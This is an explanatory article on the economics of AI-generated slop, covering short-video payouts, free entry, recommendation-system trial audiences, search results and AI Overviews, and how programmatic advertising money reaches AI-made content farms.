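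Kapwing also created a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 Shorts that YouTube offered. The first 16 contained no AI slop or "brainrot", Kapwing's word for compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often made with AI. Of the 500, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were brainrot. These results don't support the claim in Daily Dot's *Make it stop* that 20% of YouTube videos are slop, because the test covered only Shorts shown to one account with no viewing history, and Kapwing described the 104 as AI-generated, a wider category than slop. Since the test recorded what YouTube showed a new viewer, it is closer to a measure of attention than of uploads.

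Kapwing, which TheWrap calls an AI-tool company, has a commercial interest in the subject because a striking number about AI video brings it publicity among potential customers. The view counts are public, so anyone can check them. The $117 million figure is much weaker, yet it tends to appear beside them as if it were equally solid.

### Who earns, and where

High-volume short video can also make money without AI. The YouTube creator Bennett Santora told Digiday that he and his partners run a network of short-form channels that gets tens of millions of views a month and earns 15 to 30 cents per thousand views. At 20 million views, the partners would share $3,000 to $6,000 a month, which is a decent income in some countries but a poor one in others.

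Many producers of AI slop live in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to PPC Land. Platforms pay according to where the viewers are. YouTube divides its Shorts money separately for each country, and Meta says that payouts vary with the viewers' region. A producer in a poorer country who reaches Americans therefore earns American advertising rates while paying local living costs. In his best month, Garilao earned more than he would in a year at the entry-level jobs he expects to find after graduating.

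Living in a poorer country can also exclude creators from platform payments. TikTok does not admit South African creators to its rewards programme, even those with audiences of millions, according to eNCA's *TikTok Ripoff?* (2026). Nigerian creators are not eligible either, according to Ukoh's *Will TikTok's New Payment Model Finally Benefit Nigerian Creators* (2026). X's programme is open to creators in both countries.

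Slop also comes from richer countries. Kapwing found 20 slop channels among the top 100 in Pakistan and 14 in Egypt, but also 11 in South Korea, nine in the United States and eight in Spain. South Korea's slop channels had the most views of any country's, 8.45 billion. One channel, Three Minutes Wisdom, appears to add to its advertising income through an affiliate link to Coupang, South Korea's largest online shop, which pays a commission on purchases.

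Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed people in the trade, including several in China. One interviewee said that China's short-video market was close to saturation, so producers had to look for viewers abroad. A common method is to take a video that is already popular on Douyin, China's counterpart to TikTok, mute it, add AI-generated narration in another language, and post it on TikTok. The dubbing is clumsy and the subtitles are full of mistakes, but many of these videos get hundreds of thousands of views. Some producers run dozens of accounts for viewers in different countries, in languages from French to Indonesian, and call this an "account matrix".

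Translating clips from Douyin and reposting them on TikTok improves on random guessing, because millions of viewers have already liked them. The producer pays only for translation. TikTok's rules reward original content, so the method depends on its systems failing to detect the copy.

One of the interviewees, Xiaonan, started after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each. He said during a live-streamed tutorial with more than 1,000 viewers that he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in a single month. He also charges for access to a chat group where he shares his best prompts, headlines and hashtags, and he sells classes with two partners. His claim about his earnings may well be true, but it also promotes the chat group and classes.

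Selling lessons can pay much better than making clips. PPC Land mentions a $17.99 course on making AI cat videos for TikTok. At the Shorts rate, one sale earns as much as 90,000 views would. If 100 of a tutorial's 1,000 viewers bought such a course, the seller would earn about $1,800, as much as from 9 million Shorts views. The seller also keeps earning whether or not the method works for the buyers. X now refuses to pay for posts that are only about how to earn money on the platform.

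Xiaonan says his students include many housewives, unemployed people and college students. One producer, a stay-at-home mother, told Tang and Wikström that the work was more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food, and that she could do it at any time with just a phone.

### Free entry

Economists say a market has free entry when anyone can join it. If the average producer makes a profit, newcomers arrive and compete for the same customers until the profit is gone. The market for AI videos comes close to free entry, since making them takes little money, no qualifications and a few hours of practice.

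Suppose generated clips get 1 billion views a month in total, worth $200,000 at 20 cents per thousand. If a clip costs $1 to make, producers as a group make money until they publish 200,000 clips a month, when the average clip gets 5,000 views and breaks even. If the cost then falls to 10 cents, producers earn more at first, which attracts newcomers, and supply can grow to 2 million clips a month before the average clip, now with 500 views, only breaks even again.

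In this example, uploads rise tenfold while total attention and money stay the same, so cheaper generation leaves the average producer no better off in the end. Results also vary widely around that average. If each hit gets 5 million views, 200 hits a month account for the entire billion views, and every other clip gets none.

How newcomers reduce everyone's income depends on how the platform sets its payments. TikTok's first scheme, the Creator Fund, began in 2020 with $200 million, as Fortune (2023) reports, and later grew to $2 billion. If the sum is fixed, every additional paid view lowers the rate, r, for all the others. PPC Land puts the fund's rate at 2 to 4 cents per thousand views. The comedian Pat Beutow, who averaged about 2 million views a month, told Fortune that he soon saw he couldn't live on it. At those rates he would have earned $40 to $80 a month. YouTube's pool for Shorts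 grows with the adverts it sells, so newcomers there mostly reduce the views per clip, V, rather than the rate.

The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) attributes a later change to the same crowding. In March 2024 TikTok replaced a trial programme, the Creativity Program Beta, with its current rewards programme, which uses a new payment formula. The Blog Herald argues that under the old formula too many videos were competing for the same advertising money. It cites TikTok's statement that the new formula rewards engaging content "rather than favoring accounts with an excessive amount of videos". On this reading, TikTok dealt with the crowding by letting fewer videos share the money.

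Thresholds, invitations and country lists make entry harder than it is in the simple theory. Producers already inside can keep earning a profit because newcomers have to work for months without pay before they can compete for it. People with a better sense of what viewers enjoy, like Garilao, can also earn more than average for a long time.

The theory is too optimistic about producers in other ways, though, because it assumes that they know their chances. They see the successful channels that recommendation systems show them, and they read that a monkey channel makes $4.25 million a year, but they don't see the channels that nobody watched. If newcomers believe that a hit is twice as likely as it is, they'll keep arriving until the average clip that costs $1 to make earns only 50 cents. Producers as a group then lose money every month, although each newcomer has what looks like a good reason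 to join. People keep buying lottery tickets in the same way, even though the average ticket loses money, and Koebler describes the producers' aim as winning the "algorithmic lottery".

Many producers also don't count their own time as a cost. An unemployed person who makes clips on a free plan loses no money when the clips fail, and may continue for an income that someone with a job would refuse. When such people give up, others can replace them within days. Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026) cites YouTube's chief executive as saying that more than a million channels used AI tools in December 2025. Most were probably not making slop, but all already had the tools to start.

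## How ranking systems hand out attention to new content

A recommendation system predicts how people will react to an item mainly from how others have already reacted to it. A new upload has no reactions yet, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Platforms address this by showing the upload to a few people and measuring how they react.

### The trial audience

Instagram describes how it tests its short videos, called reels, in Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025):

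1. The software picks a small audience that it expects to enjoy the reel, including people who don't follow the account.
2. It records how long they watch and whether they like, comment on or share the reel.
3. The reels that do best go to a slightly wider audience, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on.

Instagram used to rank recommended reels mainly by how the account's own followers reacted, which favoured accounts with many followers. Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* announced a new system in 2024 that gives every eligible reel a trial. YouTube does something similar with Shorts. In ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm*, a YouTube executive named Sherman describes a "seed audience" whose reactions determine whether a clip's traffic grows a lot or tapers off.

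Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, describe how a trial of this kind worked on a Google platform with billions of users. They reserved one slot in the feed for new or little-seen items. A model compares the features of new items with what the user has watched before and picks 50 candidates. The software then drops any that enough people have already seen and estimates how often each of the rest earns a "good click", meaning a click followed by at least ten seconds of viewing. A slower, more accurate model chooses one of the ten most promising.

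If an item has had n showings and x good clicks, the average estimate of its good-click rate is:

estimated rate = (α + x) / (α + β + n)

Here α and β describe a typical new item. Suppose α is 1 and β is 19, so that an item nobody has seen starts with an estimated rate of 5%. One good click in ten showings raises the estimate to 6.7%, and ten in 100 raise it to 9.2%. The observed rate is 10% both times, but the larger trial has more weight. The system also draws a rate at random from the range that the evidence still allows, so an item with few showings occasionally gets a high draw and another try.

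Wang and Lu's team tested the reserved slot for a month. The number of items shown more than 1,000 times a day rose by 7.2%, and people spent 5.5% more time on the work of small creators. The trials reduced total viewing time by 0.12%. Creators also uploaded more, and the increase grew over the month. Giving newcomers a better chance therefore also gives people a reason to publish more.

### A free ticket

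Each upload in effect gets a free trial. The producer pays to make the clip but pays nothing to show it to the first viewers, so a in the profit equation is zero. If 100 people each watch for five seconds before scrolling on, a failed clip uses up more than eight minutes of human attention, and 10,000 failed clips use up nearly 1,400 hours. At the $2 CPM from the earlier example, an advertiser would pay 20 cents to reach 100 people. A minute of narrated still pictures costs about 14 cents to make, so the free exposure can be worth more than the cost of the clip.

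A failed video also does little harm to the producer's later ones. YouTube tells creators that its system relies more on how viewers respond to each video than on the channel it came from, and that the system has no information about which videos earn money. YouTube also says that uploading more often doesn't make views grow faster from one upload to the next. If frequency makes no difference to how each video does, someone who posts ten times as many videos can expect about ten times as many views in total.

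Instagram goes further and advises creators to post regularly, because any reel might reach a huge new audience. It also offers "trial reels", which go only to people who don't follow the account, so a creator can test a clip without boring existing fans. The main deterrent in these descriptions is Sherman's warning that posting many low-quality clips can count against a creator. That risk is smaller for operators who spread their clips over several accounts.

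Producers can also cheaply improve a new video's chances by changing its packaging. Before anyone has watched a video, platforms rank it with models that use its cover, title and frames. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) edited only the packaging of new videos and simulated how a platform would process them. The edits raised a video by 32 percentile points among audiences unrelated to its subject, enough to move it from the middle of the ranking to the top fifth. A model that used only the body of the video ranked new items best. The effect on a real platform may be smaller, but a new cover picture costs only a few cents and the possible gain is large.

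### Watching time and satisfaction

A system that optimises for watching time ranks items by how long each viewer is predicted to watch them. Suppose viewers watch one 30-second clip for an average of 24 seconds, and 10% are glad afterwards that they saw it. They watch another for an average of 18 seconds, and 60% are glad. The system would show the first clip to more people, even though a smaller share of its viewers valued it.

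People usually watch things they like for longer, so watch time and enjoyment often go together. But *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, points out that a long watch can come from enjoyment or passive viewing, and a short one from boredom or from getting what you wanted quickly. Video length also distorts the measure, because total seconds favour long videos and the share watched favours short ones.

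Their remedy uses two models. The first predicts a viewer's reaction only from factors unrelated to how well the video suits the viewer, such as the video's length and the viewer's habits. The second uses watch time, likes, dislikes and answers to satisfaction surveys to learn what the first leaves unexplained. In tests on YouTube Shorts, the new system raised a measure of viewers' enjoyment by 2.67%. The paper doesn't define that measure, but the gain means that the old system had been passing over some videos that viewers would have enjoyed more.

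Meta (2026) asked randomly chosen users of Facebook's video feed how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a true interest, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time.

So a clip can pass its trial without pleasing anyone. A viewer who waits to see what the spider in the shopping mall will turn into next adds as much watch time as one who is enjoying the video. Both companies are trying to correct for this, and YouTube says its system also considers whether viewers are satisfied. But few people like a clip or answer a survey, while everyone who sees it generates watch time, so watch time remains the easiest measure for producers to target.

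### When trial views run short

A trial also has to be large enough to tell good items from bad ones. Suppose a platform can spare 100 million trial views a day. With 1 million uploads, each gets 100 views. If 5% of all users would like an item, the share of its 100 trial viewers who like it will differ from 5% by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.022

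The standard error is about 2 percentage points. With 10 million uploads, each item gets ten trial views and the standard error rises to about 7 points, which is larger than the rate the platform is trying to measure.

Now suppose that good items have a true like rate of 5% and bad ones 2%, and that the platform promotes everything above a minimum number of likes:

| | 100 trial views | 10 trial views |
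|---|---|---|
| Likes needed for promotion | 4 | 1 |
| Good items promoted | 74% | 40% |
| Bad items promoted | 14% | 18% |

With 100 trial views each, a good item is more than five times as likely to pass as a bad one, but with ten it is only about twice as likely. As uploads increase and each item gets fewer trial views, mass posting therefore becomes more attractive, because producers gain less from taking care and lose little by simply posting more.

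Good items can also fail permanently, and a few bored viewers at the start can be enough to cause this. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026), a paper on paid promotion, explains that if an item collects good reactions too slowly, the system's estimate of its potential falls below the cut-off and the system stops recommending it.

In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) go further and argue that trial viewing will fail once supply grows fast enough. Zou's team has made professional short videos for more than ten years, and a five-minute science video used to take it five days. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which can write a program that draws an explainer video frame by frame. The team now makes three to five such videos a day, with Zou checking each one. Without the checks it could make 20 a day, about 100 times the old rate.

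Zou and Xu expect the growth to be lopsided. Anyone can use AI to make what they call service-type content, which people watch to meet some need, but better tools don't multiply the number of people with something to say. They start from a limit on information. If each trial view yields on average b units of information about an item's quality, the platform has T trial views a day and producers upload N items, then:

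information per item ≤ b × T / N

Total viewing on a platform depends on how much time users have, so it doesn't rise when the number of uploads does. If uploads grow tenfold, the platform can give each item a tenth of the trial views, which makes selection close to random. Or it can keep the trials at full size and use ten times as much of its users' time on them. If untested items took up 10% of viewing before, they would then take up all of it.

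Dilution makes this worse even when the trials stay accurate. Suppose 90% of good items and 10% of mediocre ones pass their trial. If 5% of uploads are good, about a third of the items that pass are good. If only 0.05% of uploads are good, fewer than one in 200 of the items that pass are good, because there are so many mediocre items that even the 10% that pass far outnumber the good ones.

Zou and Xu simulate the two effects together, with three rounds of trials that show items to 100, 500 and then 2,500 viewers. Good items start as 5% of uploads, and the total number of trial views in each round is fixed. Almost all items that reach the last round are good until uploads triple. When uploads grow tenfold, about 12% of those items are good, and when uploads grow a hundredfold, about 0.1% are. If the number of good items also grows a hundredfold, only about 10% of the items in the last round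 are good.

Zou and Xu acknowledge that their simulation uses invented numbers. When they halved or doubled one setting at a time, the supply at which fewer than half of the finalists were good ranged from three to 40 times the original. Doubling three settings in the platform's favour raised it to between 50 and nearly 200 times, though users would then spend a fifth of their time on trials. The predicted decline is therefore more believable than any date for it. The hundredfold figure also describes what one team could produce, not the growth of uploads on any platform, and platforms haven't published numbers for this kind of video.

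The assumption that attention is fixed is roughly true. Instagram says the time people spent watching video there grew by a double-digit percentage in a year, but nobody's viewing will rise tenfold. The assumption that a platform learns about quality only from trial views is less realistic. The Google system that Wang and Lu's team built begins with an item's features and learns from similar older items, so it has some information about a new upload before anyone views it. Platforms can also stop a bad item's trial early, test near-identical copies as one item, or refuse trials to accounts that have failed a thousand times. Each of these measures would free trial views for other uploads.

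I expect the argument to survive these objections in one variation of the simulation, where all the added clips are made to barely pass the trial. Good items are then only about 7% of the finalists, even when uploads have just tripled. More trial views don't help, because the trial accurately measures something other than quality, such as how well the first three seconds hold people.

Zou and Xu propose that trusted people should choose the best work and software should then distribute it. Zou has some stake in this, having been invited to join a test of such a scheme on the Chinese platform WeChat.

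### Two investigations of real feeds

Journalists and researchers outside the platforms can't see the trials, but they can study the results. The best-known attempt is Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, a New York Times investigation from early 2026 into what YouTube recommends to small children. Over several weeks, Times reporters opened a private browser, watched a video from a popular children's channel such as CoComelon or Ms. Rachel, and scrolled through the Shorts that YouTube recommended, 15 minutes at a time. They examined more than 1,000 videos by eye, looking for YouTube's AI label or visual errors, and used detection software as a further check.

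In one 15-minute session after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. That session probably held only a few dozen clips, though people often repeat the figure as if it described children's YouTube as a whole. It is also a count of videos with AI visuals, not of slop. The Times gave no share for all 1,000 videos. Kapwing's test on a new account found about half the session's share, and neither result shows what an average child sees.

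Many of the clips in the investigation, none much longer than 30 seconds, had millions of views despite warped faces, garbled text and stories that made no sense. A two-year-old can't search for something better and is unlikely to press "not interested". One mother told the Times that her daughter had worked out how to scroll through Shorts on the mother's account. The system has little to go on with such a viewer except whether she keeps watching, so in a toddler's feed the trial measures satisfaction almost entirely by watch time.

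Producers know this. A speaker in a discussion published by Brookings (2026), a think tank in Washington, recalled YouTubers who taught others to earn money from children's attention with AI videos. Their advice was "Just make them at scale and something will trend". Not all producers describe their work this way. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher who runs a channel of AI animals and sing-along songs from Sargodha in Pakistan, told the Times that she was following a model that children's television has used for years.

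DFRLab thinks the war-news network it studied fits a pattern of testing themes to see which gets the strongest reaction. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several of the 26 channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan, then switched in parallel to Ukraine, and some later moved to Iran. The channels, in English and Russian, also copied one another's videos and had similar names and artwork. Eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later restarted together. One of the network's invented stories was the destruction of the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv.

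Individual videos had anywhere from a few views to millions, and the smallest channel had 13 subscribers. One channel had more than 1 billion of the network's 1.8 billion views. That total covers each channel's lifetime, and some of the accounts are years old, the oldest dating from 2007. DFRLab suspects that the operators repurposed them in 2025, so some of the views may belong to older videos made without AI. DFRLab saw adverts on the videos but couldn't tell whether the operators received any of the money. It infers that YouTube's recommendations spread the videos well beyond the channels' subscribers, which is plausible, but only YouTube has the data to confirm it.

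### AI articles in search results

A search engine can rank a new page without a trial audience, because it can match the page to a person's query and compare it with other pages on the subject. Generated articles have had more difficulty getting attention through search than through feeds.

*AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) reported on the marketing firm Graphite's first study, of 65,000 web addresses, which found that AI articles had briefly outnumbered human ones before the two levelled off. Graphite's follow-up, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, used three detection programs to classify 55,400 English-language articles drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It found that AI had written most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 48% after two years and 49.9% in the first quarter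 of 2026.

Graphite tested the programs on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release, almost certainly written by people, and each program flagged fewer than 2% of them. On average, the programs also missed fewer than 2% of the articles Graphite itself generated. The tests didn't include AI drafts that a person had rewritten. Common Crawl also lacks some pages, including those of publishers that block it.

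The share of AI-generated articles in search results is much lower. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. AI had generated 14% of the articles on those pages and only 7% of those ranked first. It had generated 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, cited in their answers.

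Even these figures are probably too high. The detector in this study wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles. If its error rate was the same here, the true AI share was about 10% overall and about 3% in first place. AI-generated articles therefore make up about half of new articles but perhaps a tenth of search results.

Graphite's count doesn't prove that Google marks articles down because AI wrote them. A page's rank depends on many things, and a content farm's site may be new and have few links from other sites. Google also has rules against mass-produced pages. Graphite counted places in the results, not visits. It also sells advice on search marketing, so it has some interest in telling companies that cheap articles don't work.

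Graphite suspects that the AI share of new articles has stopped growing because publishers noticed that AI articles do poorly in search. That would fit the theory of free entry. If people still write as many articles as before, AI has only doubled the supply, and in Zou and Xu's simulation trial viewing still works when supply triples. Some web farms also avoid the search test by reaching readers through feeds. Brown Brothers Media's sites, for example, often topped the "For You" tab of Google's news service.

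### How AI answers reduce clicks

Pages that rank well now get fewer visitors, because Google often answers the question itself. Its AI Overviews are model-written summaries of web pages that appear among the search results, often above them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses data from a panel of users, found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an overview, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Fortune (2025) credits the 8% figure to the Pew Research Center.

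The comparison can't show that overviews cause the drop, because Google may display them mostly for simple questions, which people might have settled without clicking anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026) addressed this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* with an experiment on 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a Chrome extension and used it for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for some participants, chosen at random, and removed the overviews for others, moving the remaining results up to fill the gap. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of them dropped out.

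Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw them made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8%, with a 34.5% rise in searches that led to no click. The two groups searched equally often and were equally satisfied with the results. The loss was concentrated in searches where the overview was at the top of the page. If people click equally often in searches that don't produce an overview, the loss across all searches is about 16%. All participants used desktop computers, so the effect on phones could differ.

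For a web farm, the loss lowers V, the number of views per item. At the $6 RPM used earlier, an article that drew 500 visitors from such searches earned $3.00, and with 39.8% fewer visitors it earns $1.81. The article is still worth publishing, because about two visitors cover the 1.3 cents it costs to generate the text with GPT-6 Sol. A $300 commissioned article needs 50,000 visitors to break even, and getting them now takes a search position that would once have brought about 83,000. AI answers therefore reduce income for both farms and careful publishers, but they are more likely to stop the careful publisher from producing another article.

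Overviews also change which visitors are worth pursuing. Agarwal and Sen found no fall in clicks on sponsored links, so a farm that buys visitors through search adverts keeps them. A farm that relies on its search ranking loses more than a third of its clicks wherever an overview appears.

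## Why advertising money reaches AI-made websites

Content farms that run their own websites earn most of their money from programmatic advertising. In June 2023 NewsGuard reported finding adverts for 141 major brands on AI-generated news sites, and said Google's advertising system had placed more than 90% of the adverts. The brands had paid automated systems to reach certain kinds of people rather than choosing the sites themselves, and some of those people were reading AI-generated news.

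### One advert sale

Suppose someone opens a slideshow about houseplants on a content farm. The adverts appear almost at once, after these steps:

1. Code in the page offers each advert slot to a supply-side platform, a company that sells slots for publishers.
2. The supply-side platform, or an exchange that it works with, starts an auction. It sends a bid request, which describes the slot and the visitor, to several demand-side platforms, companies that buy slots for advertisers.
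3. Each demand-side platform searches its clients' campaigns for one that suits the visitor, and bids.
4. The highest bidder wins, and its advert loads.
5. If the advertiser uses a verification company, that company's code records whether a person or a bot loaded the page and whether the advert was visible.

The advertiser pays the demand-side platform, and each company in the chain keeps a fee. These fees took 25.9% of spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a quarterly study by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body. If an advertiser pays $2.70 per thousand showings, the farm therefore receives about $2, or 0.2 cents per showing.

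The bid request gives the site's domain, the page's address, the size of the slot, the type of device and often an identifier that links the visitor to earlier browsing. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining made-for-advertising* that nothing in the request marks a site as MFA. Most MFA sites also publish ads.txt, a standard file that names the companies allowed to sell their slots. The file shows that a seller is authorised but gives no information about whether the page is worth reading. In Stanford HAI's *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that advertisers learn a lot about who sees their adverts but little about the content of the websites.

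The price therefore depends mostly on the visitor. Suppose a demand-side platform recognises someone who looked at running shoes yesterday. It estimates that one in 5,000 such people will buy a pair because of the advert, and a sale is worth $15 to the shoe company. Showing the advert once is worth 0.3 cents, or $3 per thousand showings, and the platform can bid up to that amount whether the person is reading a newspaper or the houseplant slideshow.

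The software could in principle learn that adverts on content farms sell fewer shoes, and bid less there, but it rarely has enough sales from any one site to detect the difference. The 66 advertisers that supplied data to ANA bought 20.9 billion showings in the first quarter of 2026, about 317 million each, on an average of some 50,000 websites and apps. That is about 6,300 showings per site, enough for one or two sales at the rate in the example. A site that sells half as well as a newspaper would usually produce one sale or none, but a good site could also do so by chance.

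### Buying visitors to sell them on

A content farm that pays for visitors usually places clickbait adverts on social networks or in the boxes of recommended links under news articles. It then shows each visitor enough adverts to earn back the cost. People in the trade call this arbitrage, which means buying something in one market to sell it for more in another.

Suppose a visit costs 5 cents, the visitor sees 30 adverts, and the farm receives $2 per thousand showings after fees:

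30 × $2 / 1,000 = $0.06

The farm makes a profit of 1 cent per visit, or $1,000 from 100,000 visits. Each visitor costs 5 cents to bring in, so the farm must show each one 25 adverts to break even. A news page with five adverts would earn 1 cent from the same person and lose 4 cents. Only a site crowded with adverts can afford to buy visitors this way, so these sites split one article over dozens of slides and replace the adverts every few seconds.

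The farm's margin is thin, so a small fall in advertising prices can eliminate it. The average price in ANA's benchmark fell from $5.55 per thousand showings in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.42 in the first quarter of 2026. If the farm's rate fell by the same 20%, it would earn 4.8 cents from each visitor it pays 5 cents to attract. Rijo notes that made-for-advertising (MFA) sites multiply when advertisers' budgets peak.

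Cheap generation lets operators try arbitrage on far more articles, although visitors cost as much as before. At a profit of 1 cent per visit, a $300 commissioned article needs 30,000 bought visits to repay its cost, while one of AutoBait's longest slideshows, whose pictures cost $2.24, needs 224. An operator can make 100 slideshows, spend $5 on 100 visitors for each, and continue only with the ones whose readers click through the most slides.

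The sites' own code suggests that they rely on single visits. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, compared about 10,000 websites made up mostly of machine-written text with about 14,000 others:

| Found on the site | Mostly machine-written | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google AdSense, which is open to small publishers | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Advertising systems that are selective or built to raise income | 3.7% | 6.3% |
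| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Newsletter and similar tools | 2.3% | 7.1% |

Not all the machine-written sites are slop, since many belong to plumbers, clinics and other businesses that use a model to write about their services. But one group of 18 sites shared an AdSense account, so one payee received all their advertising money. Each site covered a single narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with a generated portrait. Together the sites had more than 290,000 posts. At GPT-6 Sol's price of 1.3 cents per 1,000-word article, the text for all those posts would cost about $3,800.

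Advertisers who inspect an MFA site may not see the adverts that other visitors see. According to Rijo, the research firm Jounce Media found that many such sites show no adverts to people who type in the address but fill the page with them for people who arrive from a social network, a search engine or a recommended link.

AI-generated adverts can also draw visitors to these sites. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes adverts in which AI-generated women offer companionship. Clicking leads to paid search results and AI-generated pages packed with real brands' adverts. DoubleVerify counted more than 2 million visits a month to these networks in the first quarter of 2026 and estimated that one network could take in a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

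### The July 2026 analysis

The best estimate of how much advertising money reaches these sites comes from TAG (2026). The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies companies' work against advertising fraud, published the analysis on 28 July with the ANA and Fiducia, a company that processes advertising data. Their definition of AI slop requires low quality as well as mass production with little human input, so it leaves out content such as AI summaries of match scores and articles that a person has edited and added a view to.

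Two companies classified the advertising separately, using the same underlying data for the first quarter of 2026:

| | Whole websites | Individual pages |
|---|---|---|
| Classified by | DeepSee | Mobian |
| Spending covered | $33.97 million | $14.84 million |
| Method | Judged each domain | Evaluated pages as they appear on screen, with people checking those flagged |
| Slop's share of spending | 2.4% | 1.3% |

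The page method covered 233 million web addresses and 4.45 billion ad impressions, with more than 30,000 page evaluations. Its 99% confidence interval runs from 0.98% to 1.56%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why the domain method gives 2.4%. One likely reason is that the domain method counts the money from all of a site's pages, including any decent ones. Both figures cover programmatic spending on the open web (ordinary websites, not social media).

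The share of spending that went to slop varied widely between advertisers, from 0.11% at one company to 13.84% at another. TAG found effectively no slop on known publishers' sites, but about one in 27 adverts shown on unknown domains ran on slop. Slop's share reached 4% to 8% on smaller exchanges and on those that specialise in adverts designed to look like articles.

The analysis found 11,552 slop domains. They mostly covered parenting, travel, recipes, hairstyles, personal finance and how-to advice, along with invented viral stories and revenge tales. About 30% of slop sites used a stock template, compared with 1.2% of clean sites.

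### Why quality checks rate slop highly

Slop scored better than clean websites on the usual measures of advertising quality:

| | AI slop | Clean sites |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic (visits by bots or fraud) | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewability | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Price per thousand verified showings | $7.08 | $6.15 |

Content farms can pass invalid-traffic and viewability checks, which don't measure whether a page is worth reading. Invalid-traffic checks look for bots, but a farm that buys its visitors on a social network gets real people. Viewability checks record whether enough of an advert was on the screen for long enough, typically half of it for one second. A slideshow surrounds a few lines of text with adverts, and the reader has to stay near them to find the button for the next slide. A long newspaper article has adverts near the bottom that many readers never reach. According to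 PPC Land, slop sites are built to load quickly and avoid bots because their income depends on passing these checks.

Mike Zaneis, TAG's chief executive, compares slop with a fake Hermès bag in Business Insider's *Now that's what I call an insight* (2026), because at first glance it looks like the real thing. Slop sites get only slightly better quality scores than clean ones. Out of 10,000 visits, five were invalid on slop sites and 32 on clean sites. These measures therefore can't be used to tell the two apart.

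The ANA usually counts a showing as verified only if software can measure it, a person could see it, and it is not on an MFA site. TAG classified 88% of the slop as MFA, so if the analysis used this definition, the $7.08 price applies only to the remaining 12%. That would match TAG's statement that this remainder costs more per verified showing than clean websites do. Advertisers may therefore pay a premium for only a small part of slop.

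### What a 2% share means

In *AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools* (Ostwal, 2026), Zaneis says that billions of dollars could be at stake, but he doesn't explain the figure. In 2023 the ANA put worldwide programmatic spending on the open web, excluding television, at $67.3 billion a year. If slop received 1.3% to 2.4% of that, it would get $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion. The total would reach billions only if the market has grown a lot or advertisers outside the sample spend a larger share on slop.

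Other advertisers may well do worse, because the companies in the sample had joined a programme for inspecting their own advertising and so probably take more care than most. The data also stop in March 2026. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports DoubleVerify's finding that monthly requests for adverts on slop pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. A request is only an offer of advertising space, so the number of adverts sold could have grown more slowly.

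DoubleVerify's count also suggests a much smaller total. If advertisers had bought all 834 million slots at $7.08 per thousand, they would have spent $5.9 million in the month, or about $71 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the estimate from TAG's shares. DoubleVerify probably sees only some of the market's requests, so its data are better evidence of growth than of size.

A small share of a large advertising market can support many content farms because their costs are low. If the 11,552 domains are the ones DeepSee identified, they received 2.4% of $33.97 million, an average of about $71 each. After fees, that leaves roughly $52, enough to generate 4,000 articles with GPT-6 Sol. These figures cover only one quarter's spending by the advertisers in the sample.

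AI-made sites appear to make up a far larger share of the web than of advertising spending, so their share of spending doesn't show how much slop there is. He and Govindan found that machine-written text dominated 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022, though not all of these sites are slop.

### How spending on MFA sites fell

MFA first stood for "made for AdSense", the name in the 2000s for thin pages that earned money from Google's adverts. Chris Kane, the founder of Jounce Media, estimated that arbitrage sites accounted for 5% of open-web auctions in 2020 and about 30% by mid-2023, according to Rijo. In June 2023, the ANA reported that 15% of its members' ad spending and 21% of their ad impressions went to MFA sites. Those figures imply that an impression on an MFA site cost about a third less than one elsewhere. The ANA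 first estimated worldwide spending on these sites at $13 billion a year, then revised the estimate to $10.1 billion.

| Period | Advertisers | Share of spending on MFA sites |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 21 | 15% |
| April to June 2025 | 21 | 0.6% |
| July to September 2025 | 21 | 0.5% |
| October to December 2025 | 35 | 0.4% |
| January to March 2026 | 66 | 1.1% |

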